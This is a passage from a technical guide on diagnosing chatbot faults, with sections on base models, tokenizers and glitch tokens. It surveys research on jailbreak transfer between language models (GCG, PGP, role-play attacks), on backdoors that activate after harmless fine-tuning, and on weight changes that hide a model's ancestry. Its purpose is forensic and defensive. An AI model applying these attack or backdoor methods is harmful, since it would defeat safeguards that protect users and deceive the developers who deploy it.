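| Retraining | Trains the model again with one component changed | Costs a great deal, and a single run may differ by chance |

A good matched comparison starts from the same weights. Begin and colleagues used a pair of published models that differed only in one later training step, direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour answers rated higher by people or other models. The correlation between errors in repeated runs of the same model was 0.18 before this step and 0.64 after it. But before the step, the model answered only 54% of two-option questions correctly, barely better than guessing, which would lower the correlation by itself. Begin and colleagues therefore relied more on another family, Tulu 3, in which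 the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80. This is good evidence that the training step made each model's answers more repeatable, but not that it made different companies' models fail in the same ways.

Replacing a component gives stronger evidence when the investigator tries it in both directions. If removing X from a failing chatbot fixes it, and adding X to a working one makes it fail, X is very likely a cause. A fix alone is weaker evidence. For example, a new filter that deletes any mention of a number of days would stop the chatbots from inventing deadlines, even though the lack of a filter did not cause the problem.

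Most investigators cannot retrain a large base model. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining the same model on different text and rejected it as "costly and unrealistic". Retraining a small model takes less compute, but the small model may not behave like the large one. The ranking also applies only if each test is done well, so several careful matched comparisons can provide better evidence than a single unrepeated retraining run.

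### When the right verdict is "undetermined"

*Learning When to Withdraw* (2026) illustrates when a comparison does not justify naming a cause. The study fine-tuned AI agents on two versions of a training set, but the second version changed several things at once, including how often the examples involved repairing a mistake. Each version had only one training run. The original models also ran at about four bits per weight and the fine-tuned ones at about eight, so the comparison could not separate the effect of training from that of quantization. The paper does not attribute the results to any single change and calls for a new experiment with several independent runs.

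An investigator should likewise leave the cause undetermined if:

- two suspected components always occur together and no system separates them
- a component that could explain the difference is unknown
- one of the four groups is missing and a large interaction is plausible
- the difference is no larger than the variation between training runs
- the result changes with the host, the chat template or the choice of prompts.

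Even when the cause is undetermined, a comparison can narrow the possibilities. If the shops' investigator finds rates of 62%, 58%, 6% and 4% but no independently trained model with A's tokenizer, they should report that the likely source is base A or its tokenizer, that they can't tell which, and that dataset X adds only about three percentage points, if anything.

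## Testing for a base-model fault: what transferred attacks show

An investigator who suspects that a base model is at fault can look for inputs that make it fail, then try the same inputs on other models. Security researchers do something similar when they create an attack using one model, the source, and try it on another, the target. If the attack also works on the target, it has transferred.

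An attack that transfers to a base model's descendants but rarely to other models probably exploits a weakness the descendants inherited. But attacks also transfer between models with no common ancestor, so the investigator needs to know how often that happens.

### Attacks that fool separately trained models

Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013) that they could make an image classifier mislabel a picture with changes too small for a person to notice. The altered pictures often fooled other networks too, even ones that had a different design or were trained on different pictures.

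Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, found that attacks also transferred between different kinds of model, such as neural networks and decision trees. They attacked classifiers of handwritten digits hosted by Amazon and Google by training their own model on the services' answers to 800 queries and making attacks for that model. The attacks fooled Amazon's classifier 96% of the time and Google's 89%, although nobody had copied any weights.

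Ilyas and colleagues offered an explanation for why attacks transfer in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). Pictures contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that help to predict the label. Separately trained models learn many of the same patterns, so an attack that alters those patterns can fool all of them. To show that the patterns were useful, the researchers altered pictures of dogs, for example, so that a classifier mistook them for cats, and then labelled those pictures as cats. They trained a new classifier only on these altered pictures. Every label looked wrong to a person, yet the new classifier did fairly well on ordinary pictures.

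Jailbreaks can transfer between language models from different companies. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) cites earlier results in which jailbreaks made on two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, succeeded more than 45% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 1, and more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5. Vicuna's developers trained it on people's conversations with ChatGPT, so distillation may help explain the higher figure. None of the three targets descends from Vicuna or Guanaco, so transfer alone doesn't prove common ancestry.

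### Similar models and strong transfer

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) investigated what makes jailbreaks transfer. They tested 20 chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and a judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1 by how much harmful help they gave.

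A prompt's strength was its average score on the source model. The prompt succeeded on the target model if the best of its ten answers scored at least 0.5. Collecting several answers to each prompt mattered because, for nearly one prompt in five, the scores ranged all the way from 0 to 1.

To measure how similar two models are, Angell and colleagues gave both the same 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded the numbers inside each model about 80% of the way through its layers. For each instruction, they then listed the 100 instructions with the closest numbers in each model. The similarity score is the number of instructions on both models' lists divided by the number on at least one list. If the lists share 60 instructions, 140 appear on at least one list, and the score is 60/140, or 0.43. Because the instructions are harmless, the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests doesn't affect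 the score.

Angell and colleagues considered transfer strong if the prompts that succeeded on the target model were mostly the ones that had been strongest on the source model. They measured this with the AUC, averaged over both directions. No highly similar pair of models had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, transfer followed similarity more closely.

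Weak transfer is evidence that two models are not very similar internally, but strong transfer could have several causes. Some attack prompts may work on almost any model, just as hard questions make unrelated models fail together. Even internal similarity does not establish shared ancestry, since separately trained models can come to represent text in similar ways.

### Transfer without shared weights

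Angell and colleagues then tried to increase transfer by making models more similar. In each of three experiments, they trained a student model on a teacher model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. The student and teacher came from different families, so they shared no weights. To preserve the student's ability to refuse, they added 5,120 of its own refusals to the training data, and they used none of the teacher's answers to harmful requests.

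With Gemma 2 27B as the teacher and Qwen2.5 14B as the student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning the number of instructions shared by the two models' lists rose from about 44 to about 59. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that worked on the student became more likely to work on the teacher, both for the standard prompts and for new attacks made on the student.

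The published version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* concludes that transfer comes from similar internal representations rather than incidental flaws. The distillation experiments support this, but they cover only three teacher-student pairs, each with one set of training settings. Training the same students on a different model's answers would help show how much of the increase in transfer depends on the teacher.

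These results mean that distillation can look like inheritance in a transfer test. If an attack transfers unusually well between two models and the investigator has both sets of weights, comparing the weights can show whether one model was copied from the other. If there is no sign of copying, distillation is one of the remaining possibilities.

### Attacks made on a fine-tuned model's own base

Tan, Yu and Sakuma (2025), in *One Leak Away*, tested inheritance more directly. They fine-tuned eight chat models on five public datasets each, producing 40 descendants. The datasets covered general instructions, coding and mathematics, and had 8,000 to 80,000 examples. Before any attack, the base models and their descendants refused nearly all harmful requests, so fine-tuning had not removed their safeguards.

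The next table gives success rates for GCG, a standard automated attack, on harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, averaged over five descendants. Tan and colleagues counted a success only if the same prompt broke both the base model and the descendant, which gives lower figures than counting every success on the descendant. Vicuna v1.5, one of the sources in the second column, is itself a descendant of Llama 2 7B.

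| Base of the fine-tuned models | Attack made on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna | Attack made on their own base | Attack made on the fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 38.4% | 25.0% | 48.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2% | 24.2% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 23.6% | 25.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen 7B | 10.8% | 17.0% | 57.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.0% | 31.0% | 62.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 10.8% | 16.2% | 41.8% |
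| Baichuan2 7B | 21.4% | 40.8% | 68.6% |

Attack prompts made on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna worked in 38.4% of attempts against Llama 2 7B's descendants and in an average of 10.4% against the other seven families. Descendants in those seven families were also more vulnerable to prompts made on their own base model than to the Llama 2 and Vicuna prompts. For DeepSeek, the gap was only 1.6 points, and on another set of harmful requests the Llama 2 and Vicuna prompts did slightly better, at 20.4% to 19.0%. The comparison is a little uneven because the Llama 2 and Vicuna prompts were made on two models, while the own-base prompts were made on one.

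The most useful comparison is Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained separately from the 7B model but with the same tokenizer and similar data. If the tokenizer or the data had caused the weakness, the attack should have worked on both. It succeeded on only 1.2% of attempts against the 13B model's descendants. They are harder to break than the 7B model's, but not by enough to explain such a low rate, because attacks made directly on them worked 27.2% of the time. The weakness therefore seems to be in the 7B model's weights, although the difference in size could also play a part.

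Even within a family, many individual prompts stop working after fine-tuning. GCG prompts broke the unmodified Llama 2 7B on 47% of HarmBench requests and also worked on its descendants for 25.0% of requests, so about half of the successful prompts transferred. Across the eight families, the share that transferred ranged from 30% for Qwen 7B to 58% for Baichuan2. An investigator therefore learns very little from seeing a single jailbreak fail on a descendant.

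### Working out a likelihood ratio

Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a shop's chatbot descends from Llama 2 7B, and an attack prompt transferred from Llama 2 7B and Vicuna breaks it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of this result if the chatbot descends from Llama 2 7B, divided by the probability if it doesn't. Using the rates above, that is 38.4/10.4, or about 3.7, which is weak evidence for descent. If the prompt had failed, the ratio would be 61.6/89.6, or about 0.69, which is even weaker evidence against descent.

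Multiplying the separate ratios for 100 prompts can greatly overstate the evidence of descent. If 30 prompts work, the product is about 400,000, but that calculation uses a 10.4% failure rate for every other family. Descendants of DeepSeek 7B failed 23.6% of the time, so 30 successes would be no surprise if the chatbot were built on that model.

| Successes out of 100 | Ratio against the average family (10.4%) | Ratio against DeepSeek 7B (23.6%) |
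|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 400,000 | 0.6 |
| 35 | About 1.8 billion | 21 |
| 40 | About 7.7 trillion | 700 |

With 30 successes, the evidence slightly favours DeepSeek over Llama 2. With 35, it favours Llama 2 by a factor of 21. If all eight base models were equally likely beforehand, the odds were 7 to 1 against Llama 2. On the cautious assumption that all seven alternatives explain the 35 successes as well as DeepSeek does, the odds become 3 to 1 in favour of Llama 2, a probability of 75%.

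Even the ratios in the last column overstate the evidence, because they are calculated as if the prompts were independent and every descendant of Llama 2 7B failed exactly 38.4% of the time. That figure comes from five fine-tuned models. Testing more families, rather than more prompts, would solve this problem. If ancestry made no difference, Llama 2 7B's family would still have had the highest rate of the eight families about one time in eight.

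When the investigator already knows which base model the chatbot was built on, the same rates help show whether a weakness is specific to that model's family. An attack that breaks 38% of one family and 10% of the others probably exploits something in that family's base model. If it breaks 38% of every family, fixing one base model would leave most of the affected products unchanged.

### Why the choice of attack matters

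Tan and colleagues also designed an attack, PGP, to transfer from a base model to its descendants. In an early version of the paper, PGP prompts made on Llama 2 7B succeeded in 60.4% of attempts against that model's descendants. Prompts made on five other base models succeeded in 0% to 4% of attempts, averaging 0.9%. Those figures give a likelihood ratio of about 66 for each successful prompt, so PGP looked like an excellent test of ancestry.

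A later version of the paper used a different procedure to search for prompts. The new PGP worked even better on the source's own descendants, but its success rate also exceeded 60% for many pairs with different base models. On descendants tuned on the same general-instruction dataset, prompts made on the right base succeeded 62% to 83% of the time. If the right base gives 76% and an unrelated one gives 60%, the ratio is only about 1.3. In one case, prompts made on Qwen 7B worked better on DeepSeek's descendants than on Qwen's own.

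Role-play attacks can be even less specific. *GUARD* (2025) moved role-play scenarios between GPT-3.5, Vicuna 13B, LongChat 7B and Llama 2 7B. Every transfer succeeded more than 60% of the time, and the highest rate was 81.8%, so no pair of models had a rate more than about 1.4 times that of any other pair. Rates varied more for PAIR, another automated attack, with one transfer to GPT-3.5 succeeding only 27.8% of the time.

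An investigator needs a prompt that works on some models and not others, unlike an attacker, who wants one that works everywhere. The likelihood ratio also has to come from the exact attack used in the test. Using the ratio of 66 to interpret results from the newer PGP would lead an investigator to wrongly link many unrelated models.

### When attacks fail to transfer

Weak transfer doesn't prove that two models are unrelated. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 models that accept both images and text. Images they altered to jailbreak particular models worked on those models but hardly ever on others, even when the others contained the same language model. They found partial transfer only between nearly identical models, such as versions of one model from two stages of its training.

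*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* suggests that this is because text enters models as tokens, which different models can share, whereas each image model has its own component that turns pictures into internal numbers. Different models may arrange these numbers differently, so an attack that depends on one model's arrangement will usually fail on another.

The earlier version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), tested this idea on language models by attacking their internal activity instead of changing the text. These attacks worked on the models they targeted but did not transfer to others. The paper also proves, for a simple case, that two networks can give the same output for every input while representing the inputs differently. An attack on internal activity could therefore work on one model and fail on another that behaves identically. Such attacks can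 transfer between image-and-text models if their internal representations are arranged similarly enough.

Image jailbreaks are therefore useful to an investigator mainly when they transfer. If a jailbreak developed on one model also worked on a second, that would be strong evidence that the two are nearly identical. Failure to transfer is expected for most pairs of models, including some that share a language model.

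A developer can also reduce transfer on purpose. Tan and colleagues rearranged and rescaled each base model's weights before fine-tuning, without changing the base model's outputs. This reduced PGP's success rate against the eight families from a range of 62.6% to 89.0% to a range of 16.4% to 33.8%. Shuffling hidden units shouldn't affect later training, so the rescaling probably caused most of the drop by changing how fine-tuning altered the models. The protected models still descended from the same base models, but a transfer test would show a much weaker link.

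Ordinary changes made less difference to PGP:

| Change to the fine-tuned model | Effect on PGP's success rate |
|---|---|
| Quantization to 4 or 8 bits | Between 5 points lower and 6 points higher |
| Further training with a reward model | 5 to 13 points lower |
| Adding 1,000 examples of refusals to the tuning data | 3 to 20 points lower |

A quantized or further tuned descendant may therefore keep much of its base model's weakness. This is less certain after heavy fine-tuning, because Tan and colleagues trained for only one pass through each dataset in their main experiments. For models with 70 billion parameters, they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones.

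### Comparing transfer within and across families

To find out whether the invented return deadlines come from base A, the shops' investigator can run a transfer test with base B as the unrelated source. The test uses ordinary customer questions, so it needs no jailbreaks:

1. Collect 100 questions that make the unmodified base A invent a deadline, and 100 that do the same to the unmodified base B. If B fails on 4% of questions, this will take about 2,500 questions.
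2. Ask both base models all 200 questions again and use only the new answers. Some questions will have made the cut because of one unlucky answer, and counting that answer would exaggerate the failure rate.
3. Ask the same questions of several versions of each base model, fine-tuned on different data.
4. Add other unrelated base models and, if one exists, a separately trained model from A's developer with the same tokenizer.
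5. Calculate the failure rate for each model, then compare the families. Ten descendants of A are still only one family.

In a test of jailbreaks, the investigator should also send the harmful requests without any attack. A model that answers them has lost its safeguards, so its failures are not evidence of transfer. If the descendants came from the chat-tuned version, the investigator should use that as the base model, because a raw pretrained model may never have learned to refuse. Reading some of the successful answers is also useful. Tan and colleagues had two people check 50 answers that their judge model had counted as successes. Of these, 37 gave specific harmful help and 13 gave vague or incomplete help.

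Using two sources distinguishes an inherited weakness from other explanations. The next table shows four possible sets of failure rates. The family advantage is the average of the two within-family rates minus the average of the two across-family rates, which is half the interaction in the earlier four-group comparison.

| A's questions, A's descendants | A's questions, B's descendants | B's questions, A's descendants | B's questions, B's descendants | Family advantage | Likely explanation |
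|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 25% | 65% | 45 points | Each family has inherited its own weak spots |
| 70% | 20% | 68% | 18% | 0 | A's descendants are weaker on all these questions |
| 70% | 68% | 20% | 18% | 0 | A's questions are harder for everyone |
| 70% | 68% | 69% | 67% | 0 | Both families have the same weakness |

With only A's questions, the first two rows would look identical. Both are compatible with a fault in base A, but not the same fault. In the first row, A's descendants fail on the particular questions that their base also fails on. In the second, they fail on almost any question, and the cause could be either base A or something that all its descendants' developers did. The last row gives no reason to single out A.

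The result for the unmodified base helps to separate these causes:

- If A fails on the questions, and so do descendants with different tuning data, the fault probably began in A or in something that went into it, such as its tokenizer or training data.
- If A answers correctly and only one descendant fails, that descendant's fine-tuning is the more likely cause.
- If A answers correctly but descendants with unrelated tuning data all fail, their developers may have used the same recipe, or fine-tuning may have activated a hidden behaviour in A.

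### Backdoors that survive or awaken after fine-tuning

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, planted during training, that a particular trigger sets off. *Watch Your Steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2026) notes in its discussion of earlier research that some backdoors survive later fine-tuning. If the investigator knows the trigger, a surviving backdoor is easy to trace with the transfer test, because the base model and its descendants react to the trigger and unrelated models should not. Without the trigger, all of the models may seem normal.

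Gloaguen and colleagues studied a different danger, in which the base model behaves normally until fine-tuning triggers the planted behaviour. This can happen even when the person fine-tuning the model uses harmless data and does not know the behaviour is there.

In one experiment, the planted behaviour was to mention McDonald's in unrelated answers. Before fine-tuning, the tampered versions of Llama 3.2 1B and Microsoft's Phi-2 did this in 0.3% of answers. Fine-tuning on coding, mathematics or medical data raised the rate to 11.3% to 48.3% for Llama and 43.8% to 65.3% for Phi-2, while fine-tuning on general instructions left it below 1% for both. Clean versions never exceeded 0.1%, whatever the fine-tuning data.

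An odd behaviour like this is much better evidence of a common source than an ordinary jailbreak. The lowest activated rate, 11.3%, is more than 100 times the highest rate for a clean model, whereas the ratio for the GCG prompts is 3.7. The investigator would still need to rule out tuning data that taught the models to mention the company.

In another experiment, fine-tuning made the tampered models easy to jailbreak. These are the success rates for Llama 3.2 3B:

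| Version | Before fine-tuning | After general instructions | After coding | After mathematics | After medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4.4% | 11.0% | 42.7% | 24.2% | 22.5% |
| Tampered | 3.1% | 55.5% | 89.9% | 94.7% | 92.1% |

An investigator who tested the models only before fine-tuning would have missed the tampering, because the tampered model had the lower rate. Its rate rose from 3.1% to 89.9% after fine-tuning on coding data, so an investigator who tested only that model might have blamed the data. The same data raised the clean model's rate by 38 points, so about 49 points of the tampered model's 87-point rise came from the tampering.

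The test for a base-model fault should therefore include fine-tuning the suspected base and a clean model of the same kind on the same harmless data. Gloaguen and colleagues found that the effect varied with the dataset, so the investigator should try several. If the suspected base is a copy from an intermediary, the original developer's version can serve as the clean model, and comparing the two sets of weights will show whether anyone changed them. If the tampering happened before the developer released the model, there may be no clean version. The investigator will then have to use a different base model of similar size, which is a weaker comparison.

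## Testing for a tokenizer fault

A failure that appears across a family of models may come from how their shared tokenizer splits text. In the best-documented tokenizer faults, the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular string, such as a username or a product code, and then it gives a bizarre answer. If the failing prompts have no string in common, the tokenizer is a less likely cause. The investigator should still check the deployer's instructions for odd strings, because the model reads those instructions with every message.

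### How a string earns a token

Most language models use a vocabulary built with byte-pair encoding (BPE). The developer runs BPE on a sample of text. It starts from single characters or bytes, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often, and merges that pair into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the planned size. Suppose a small sample has the word "cat" ten times and "car" six times, and that its other words contain no "ca" and only rarer pairs:

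| Step | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c + a | 16 | ca |
| 2 | ca + t | 10 | cat |
| 3 | ca + r | 6 | car |

The tokenizer splits new text by applying the same merges in the same order, so "cat" and "car" each become one token. The token "ca" stays in the vocabulary, but it no longer occurs anywhere in the sample, because every "ca" is now part of a longer token. A model trained on this text never sees it. If a user types "cab", the tokenizer produces "ca" and "b", and the model has to read a token it has learned nothing about. Leftovers of this kind make up about 10% of the tokens in major tokenizers, according to research that Miyashita (2026) cites in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*

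A token can also be rare because the developer built the vocabulary from one collection of text and trained the model on another. A string that occurs thousands of times in the first collection gets its own token. If the developer then filters out the pages that contain the string, the token hardly ever appears in training. Researchers call such tokens "under-trained" and use "glitch token" for any token that makes a model behave erratically.

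### The SolidGoldMagikarp discovery

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found glitch tokens while studying how GPT-2 and a related model, GPT-J, represent tokens. They grouped tokens with similar embeddings, looked for the token nearest the centre of each group, and kept getting the same strange strings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp". When they asked ChatGPT to repeat that string, it answered "distribute", and when they asked it to repeat " TheNitromeFan", it answered "182". A version of GPT-3 answered some of these requests with insults.

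They then asked the GPT-3 model to repeat every one of its 50,257 tokens, and rechecked the few thousand failures with ChatGPT. This left 374 problem tokens, of which they considered about 133 truly weird. Many of the other 241 were fragments such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website". An investigator should count these separately, because completing a fragment is a sensible guess.

A follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp III glitch token archaeology*, traced many of the strings to their sources. Several were the names of Reddit users who posted in a forum where people count upwards, one number per comment. Others came from game logs or, like "quickShip" and "inventoryQuantity", from online shop software. A shop's chatbot that reads raw product records could easily receive these shop strings as input. Commenters on the original post, *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation*, suggested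 that the counting forum was in the text used to build the vocabulary, but that OpenAI filtered it out before training the model. This fits the evidence, although the commenters could not check it against OpenAI's data.

Newer models have glitch tokens too. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, cite user reports of them in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

### Finding under-trained tokens

Asking a model to repeat its whole vocabulary is slow. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, use the model's weights to narrow the search:

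1. They turn each token into text and tokenize that text again. If this doesn't give back the same token, ordinary text can never produce it, and they set it aside.
2. They rank the remaining tokens by how little training seems to have affected them. In many models, a token's input embedding changes only when the token appears in the training text, apart from a setting called weight decay that steadily shrinks it. Unused tokens therefore end up with embeddings close to zero. Some models use the same embeddings for input and output, and for these the method measures how closely each embedding points in the same direction as those of tokens known to be unused.
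3. They take the most suspicious 2% and prompt the model to repeat each one. A token counts as confirmed if the model never gives it a probability of at least 1%.

Land and Bartolo checked the method against OLMo's public training data. Its ranking of tokens closely followed how often each token occurred in that data. Testing only the top 2% of the ranking found about 92% of the tokens that testing the whole vocabulary confirmed.

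They found under-trained tokens in every model they tested, typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. The results for models with the same vocabulary are the most useful for finding a cause:

| Vocabulary | Model | Confirmed under-trained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 103 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | 14 |
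| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | 178 |
| Gemma | Gemma 7B | 800 |
| Gemma | Gemma 2B | 3,161 |

EleutherAI built the GPT-NeoX vocabulary from the Pile, a text collection, and trained GPT-NeoX and Pythia on the same collection. Both models have very few under-trained tokens. OLMo's developers used that vocabulary with different training data, and their model has more than twelve times as many under-trained tokens as either. GPT-J and Phi-2 use GPT-2's vocabulary and also have more under-trained tokens than GPT-2. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" is confirmed as under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2, but not in GPT-2.

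A tokenizer fault often comes from a mismatch between a vocabulary and a model's training data. If several chatbots fail on the same token, their shared vocabulary is part of the explanation, but another model with the same vocabulary may handle that token well because its training text contained it more often. A developer could remove the fault by changing the vocabulary or by training on more text that contains the token.

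Training data may not be the only influence. The two Gemma models share a developer and a vocabulary, yet the smaller one has about four times as many under-trained tokens. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, found that the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2 shared only 33.56% of their glitch tokens, although Meta trained both on the same data. They attribute the difference to model size.

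Part of that difference may come from the test. Li and colleagues asked each model to repeat a token, spell it and count its characters, and classed it as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks. But a model can miscount the letters of a word it has seen thousands of times. Using the same tasks, Tang and colleagues found 22,026 glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, or 17% of its vocabulary. Land and Bartolo confirmed only 556 in Llama 3 8B, about 0.4% of a vocabulary of the same size. An investigator who compares models needs to use the same definition for all of them.

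### Polluted tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary

OpenAI gave GPT-4o a new vocabulary in 2024 and reused it in later models, including o1, o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had six experts label the vocabulary's long Chinese tokens (more than two characters). The experts marked 773 as polluted, including 459 that refer to online gambling and 219 that refer to pornography. According to the paper's abstract, gambling and pornography tokens make up more than 23% of the long Chinese tokens. According to its detailed results, all polluted tokens together make up 46.6%.

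The researchers then asked OpenAI's models to repeat ordinary and polluted Chinese tokens:

| Model | Ordinary tokens repeated correctly | Polluted tokens repeated correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-4o | 96.0% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.7% | 51.7% |
| o4-mini | 92.6% | 36.8% |

GPT-4-turbo has an older vocabulary with none of the polluted tokens, so it splits the same phrases into shorter pieces. It repeated all of them correctly. When the models had to explain the phrases, GPT-4o's accuracy was 44.3 points lower for the polluted tokens than for ordinary ones, and GPT-4-turbo's was 13.9 points lower. Some of the phrases are evidently harder to explain with either vocabulary, which leaves a gap of about 30 points between the models. That gap may not be entirely due to the vocabulary, because OpenAI also trained the two models differently.

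It is uncertain why the newer models handle these tokens so badly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the phrases entered the pretraining data through spam pages, often next to each other, but were missing from later training. As evidence, they note that a model given one polluted token tends to reply with others, so it must have learned some connection between them.

Miyashita's results suggest that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B was trained on little text containing a group of Chinese gambling tokens, at any stage. The study scores each token by how strongly it features in the output weights, which turn the model's internal numbers into a choice of token. The average score was 9.95, and the study treated tokens below 4.07 as possible glitch tokens. The gambling tokens scored about 0.87. OpenAI may have built the vocabulary from uncleaned text and then removed the spam before training,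 as readers of the SolidGoldMagikarp post suspected of GPT-2. But Miyashita did not test the score against a labelled set of glitch tokens, and some low-scoring tokens may be rare words.

Offensive strings in a vocabulary can also point to the opposite problem, which is that they appeared too often in the pretraining data. In both the base and chat-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Miyashita found offensive words among the tokens favoured by some of the strongest patterns in the output weights. Miyashita inferred that these words were over-represented in the pretraining data, but only from the weights, without counts from the data itself.

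Under-trained tokens and over-represented words call for different tests and repairs. A model mishandles an under-trained token when someone types it, and splitting the text differently may help. Over-represented words may appear in answers unprompted, and changing how the tokenizer splits the user's message would not remove what the model learned from its data.

### Testing a suspected token

Suppose a shop's chatbot talks nonsense whenever a customer mentions a certain product. The investigator should first run the failing message through the exact tokenizer the chatbot uses, to see whether the product name is a single token. Spaces matter because many vocabularies have separate tokens for a word with and without a space in front.

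The version of the tokenizer software matters too. In OLMo's tokenizer, Land and Bartolo found more than 200 tokens for combinations of spaces and line breaks that ordinary text could not produce, yet the model had apparently seen many of them in training. Part of the cause was a change in a widely used software library. A model's text can therefore be split differently in use than in training, even if its vocabulary is unchanged.

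When a company does not publish its tokenizer, an investigator can ask its chatbot to repeat strings that are under-trained in models with a known vocabulary. Land and Bartolo did this with Mistral's closed "medium" model, which could not repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2 models. This result fits evidence from weight tests that Miqu, a leaked Mistral model, descends from Llama 2 70B.

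#### Splitting the same text differently

An investigator who can run the model can test it on the same text split into different tokens. In the earlier example, the token "cat" would become "ca" and "t", or three single letters. The text and the weights stay the same, so if the failure disappears, it depended on the original token.

If the failure remains, the investigator should try other splits before ruling out the token as the cause. Tang and colleagues tested different splits on three models. Undoing only the last merge fixed 38% to 44% of glitch tokens, and splitting them into single characters or bytes fixed 32% to 36%, with a limit of eight added tokens. Choosing the best split for each token fixed 85% to 89%.

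An unusual split can itself cause failures. When the researchers removed the merge that creates the glitch token "rastructure" in Qwen3.8-27B, the ordinary word "Infrastructure" broke into three pieces and the model failed on that word instead. Removing the last merge for every glitch token made 6.5% of normal tokens fail in this model and 9.7% in Llama 3.1 8B. The investigator should therefore split some ordinary words in the same way and check that the model still handles them.

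#### Respelling the trigger

Most hosted chatbots accept only text, so an outsider cannot choose the tokens directly, but adding a space or hyphen or changing a capital letter usually changes how the text is split. Li and colleagues report that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 correctly described the game studio Nitrome when there was a space before the name. When they removed the space to make "TheNitrome", which is a single token, the model talked about curry dishes.

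Respelling is weaker evidence than a new split because it changes the text as well as the tokens. Tang and colleagues show a model that describes an icon library when asked about "fort awesome" but a fort-building game when asked about "fortawesome". Those two answers alone don't rule out that the space changed the meaning. A fairer comparison also adds a space to similar names that are not single tokens. If the answer changes only for "fortawesome", the token is probably the cause.

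#### Comparing models with the same vocabulary

The next step is to try the trigger on models that share the vocabulary but have separately trained weights, which helps to distinguish a tokenizer fault from a base model fault. The test should also include models with other vocabularies.

| Where the trigger fails | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Every model with the vocabulary, and no others | The token is rare in all their training data, so the vocabulary is a poor fit for models in general |
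| Only some models with the vocabulary | The vocabulary does not match those models' training data |
| Models with other vocabularies too | The string itself is obscure or confusing, however a tokenizer splits it |
| One model and its descendants | The base model's training left the token under-trained, and its descendants inherited the weak embedding |

Models can also share a weakness through the method used to build their vocabularies. Work in 2025 on TokenBreak, an attack that makes small changes to words, found that some text classifiers' weaknesses corresponded to their tokenization algorithm. Two products with different vocabularies could therefore have filters that miss the same altered words. An investigator who suspects a filter should record its tokenization algorithm as well as its vocabulary.

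#### Repairing the token

A repair can serve as a final test. Tang and colleagues' GlitchPatch replaces glitch tokens without changing the model or the tokenizer. For each known glitch token, it looks for sequences of normal tokens that spell exactly the same text, tries the most promising ones on the model, and saves the best if it passes a separate check. It then swaps in the saved sequence whenever the glitch token appears in a message.

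GlitchPatch fixed an average of 85.10% of glitch tokens on ten models from six tokenizer families, compared with 70.73% for the best method that works inside the model. It made no normal token worse, because it never replaces one. It fixed 82.2% of the tokens that the models could not repeat, leaving aside spelling and letter-counting.

The repair also helped with more realistic tasks. Tang and colleagues took 2,000 glitch tokens for each of five models and asked the models to answer questions about them, copy them exactly and complete code that contained them. The repair raised average accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8%. It also reduced the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests with glitch tokens inserted, from 23.4% to 6.1%.

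In Qwen3.8-27B, 5% of the glitch tokens could not be repaired this way because they were too short to replace with a sequence of normal tokens. A failed repair is therefore weak evidence that the token is harmless. A successful repair is good evidence that the token causes the failure in that model, but it would work whether the developer had chosen the vocabulary badly or left the string out of the training data. To tell these two causes apart, the investigator still needs the comparison between models or a count of the token in the training data.

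A repair made for a base model may not suit models derived from it. Tang and colleagues advise rebuilding the list of replacements whenever the weights or the vocabulary change, including after fine-tuning. The process took between 0.36 and 2.08 hours on eight A100 chips for the models they studied. If a glitch token in a base model affects several shops' chatbots, each shop with its own fine-tuned version would need its own list.

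## Testing for a training-data fault

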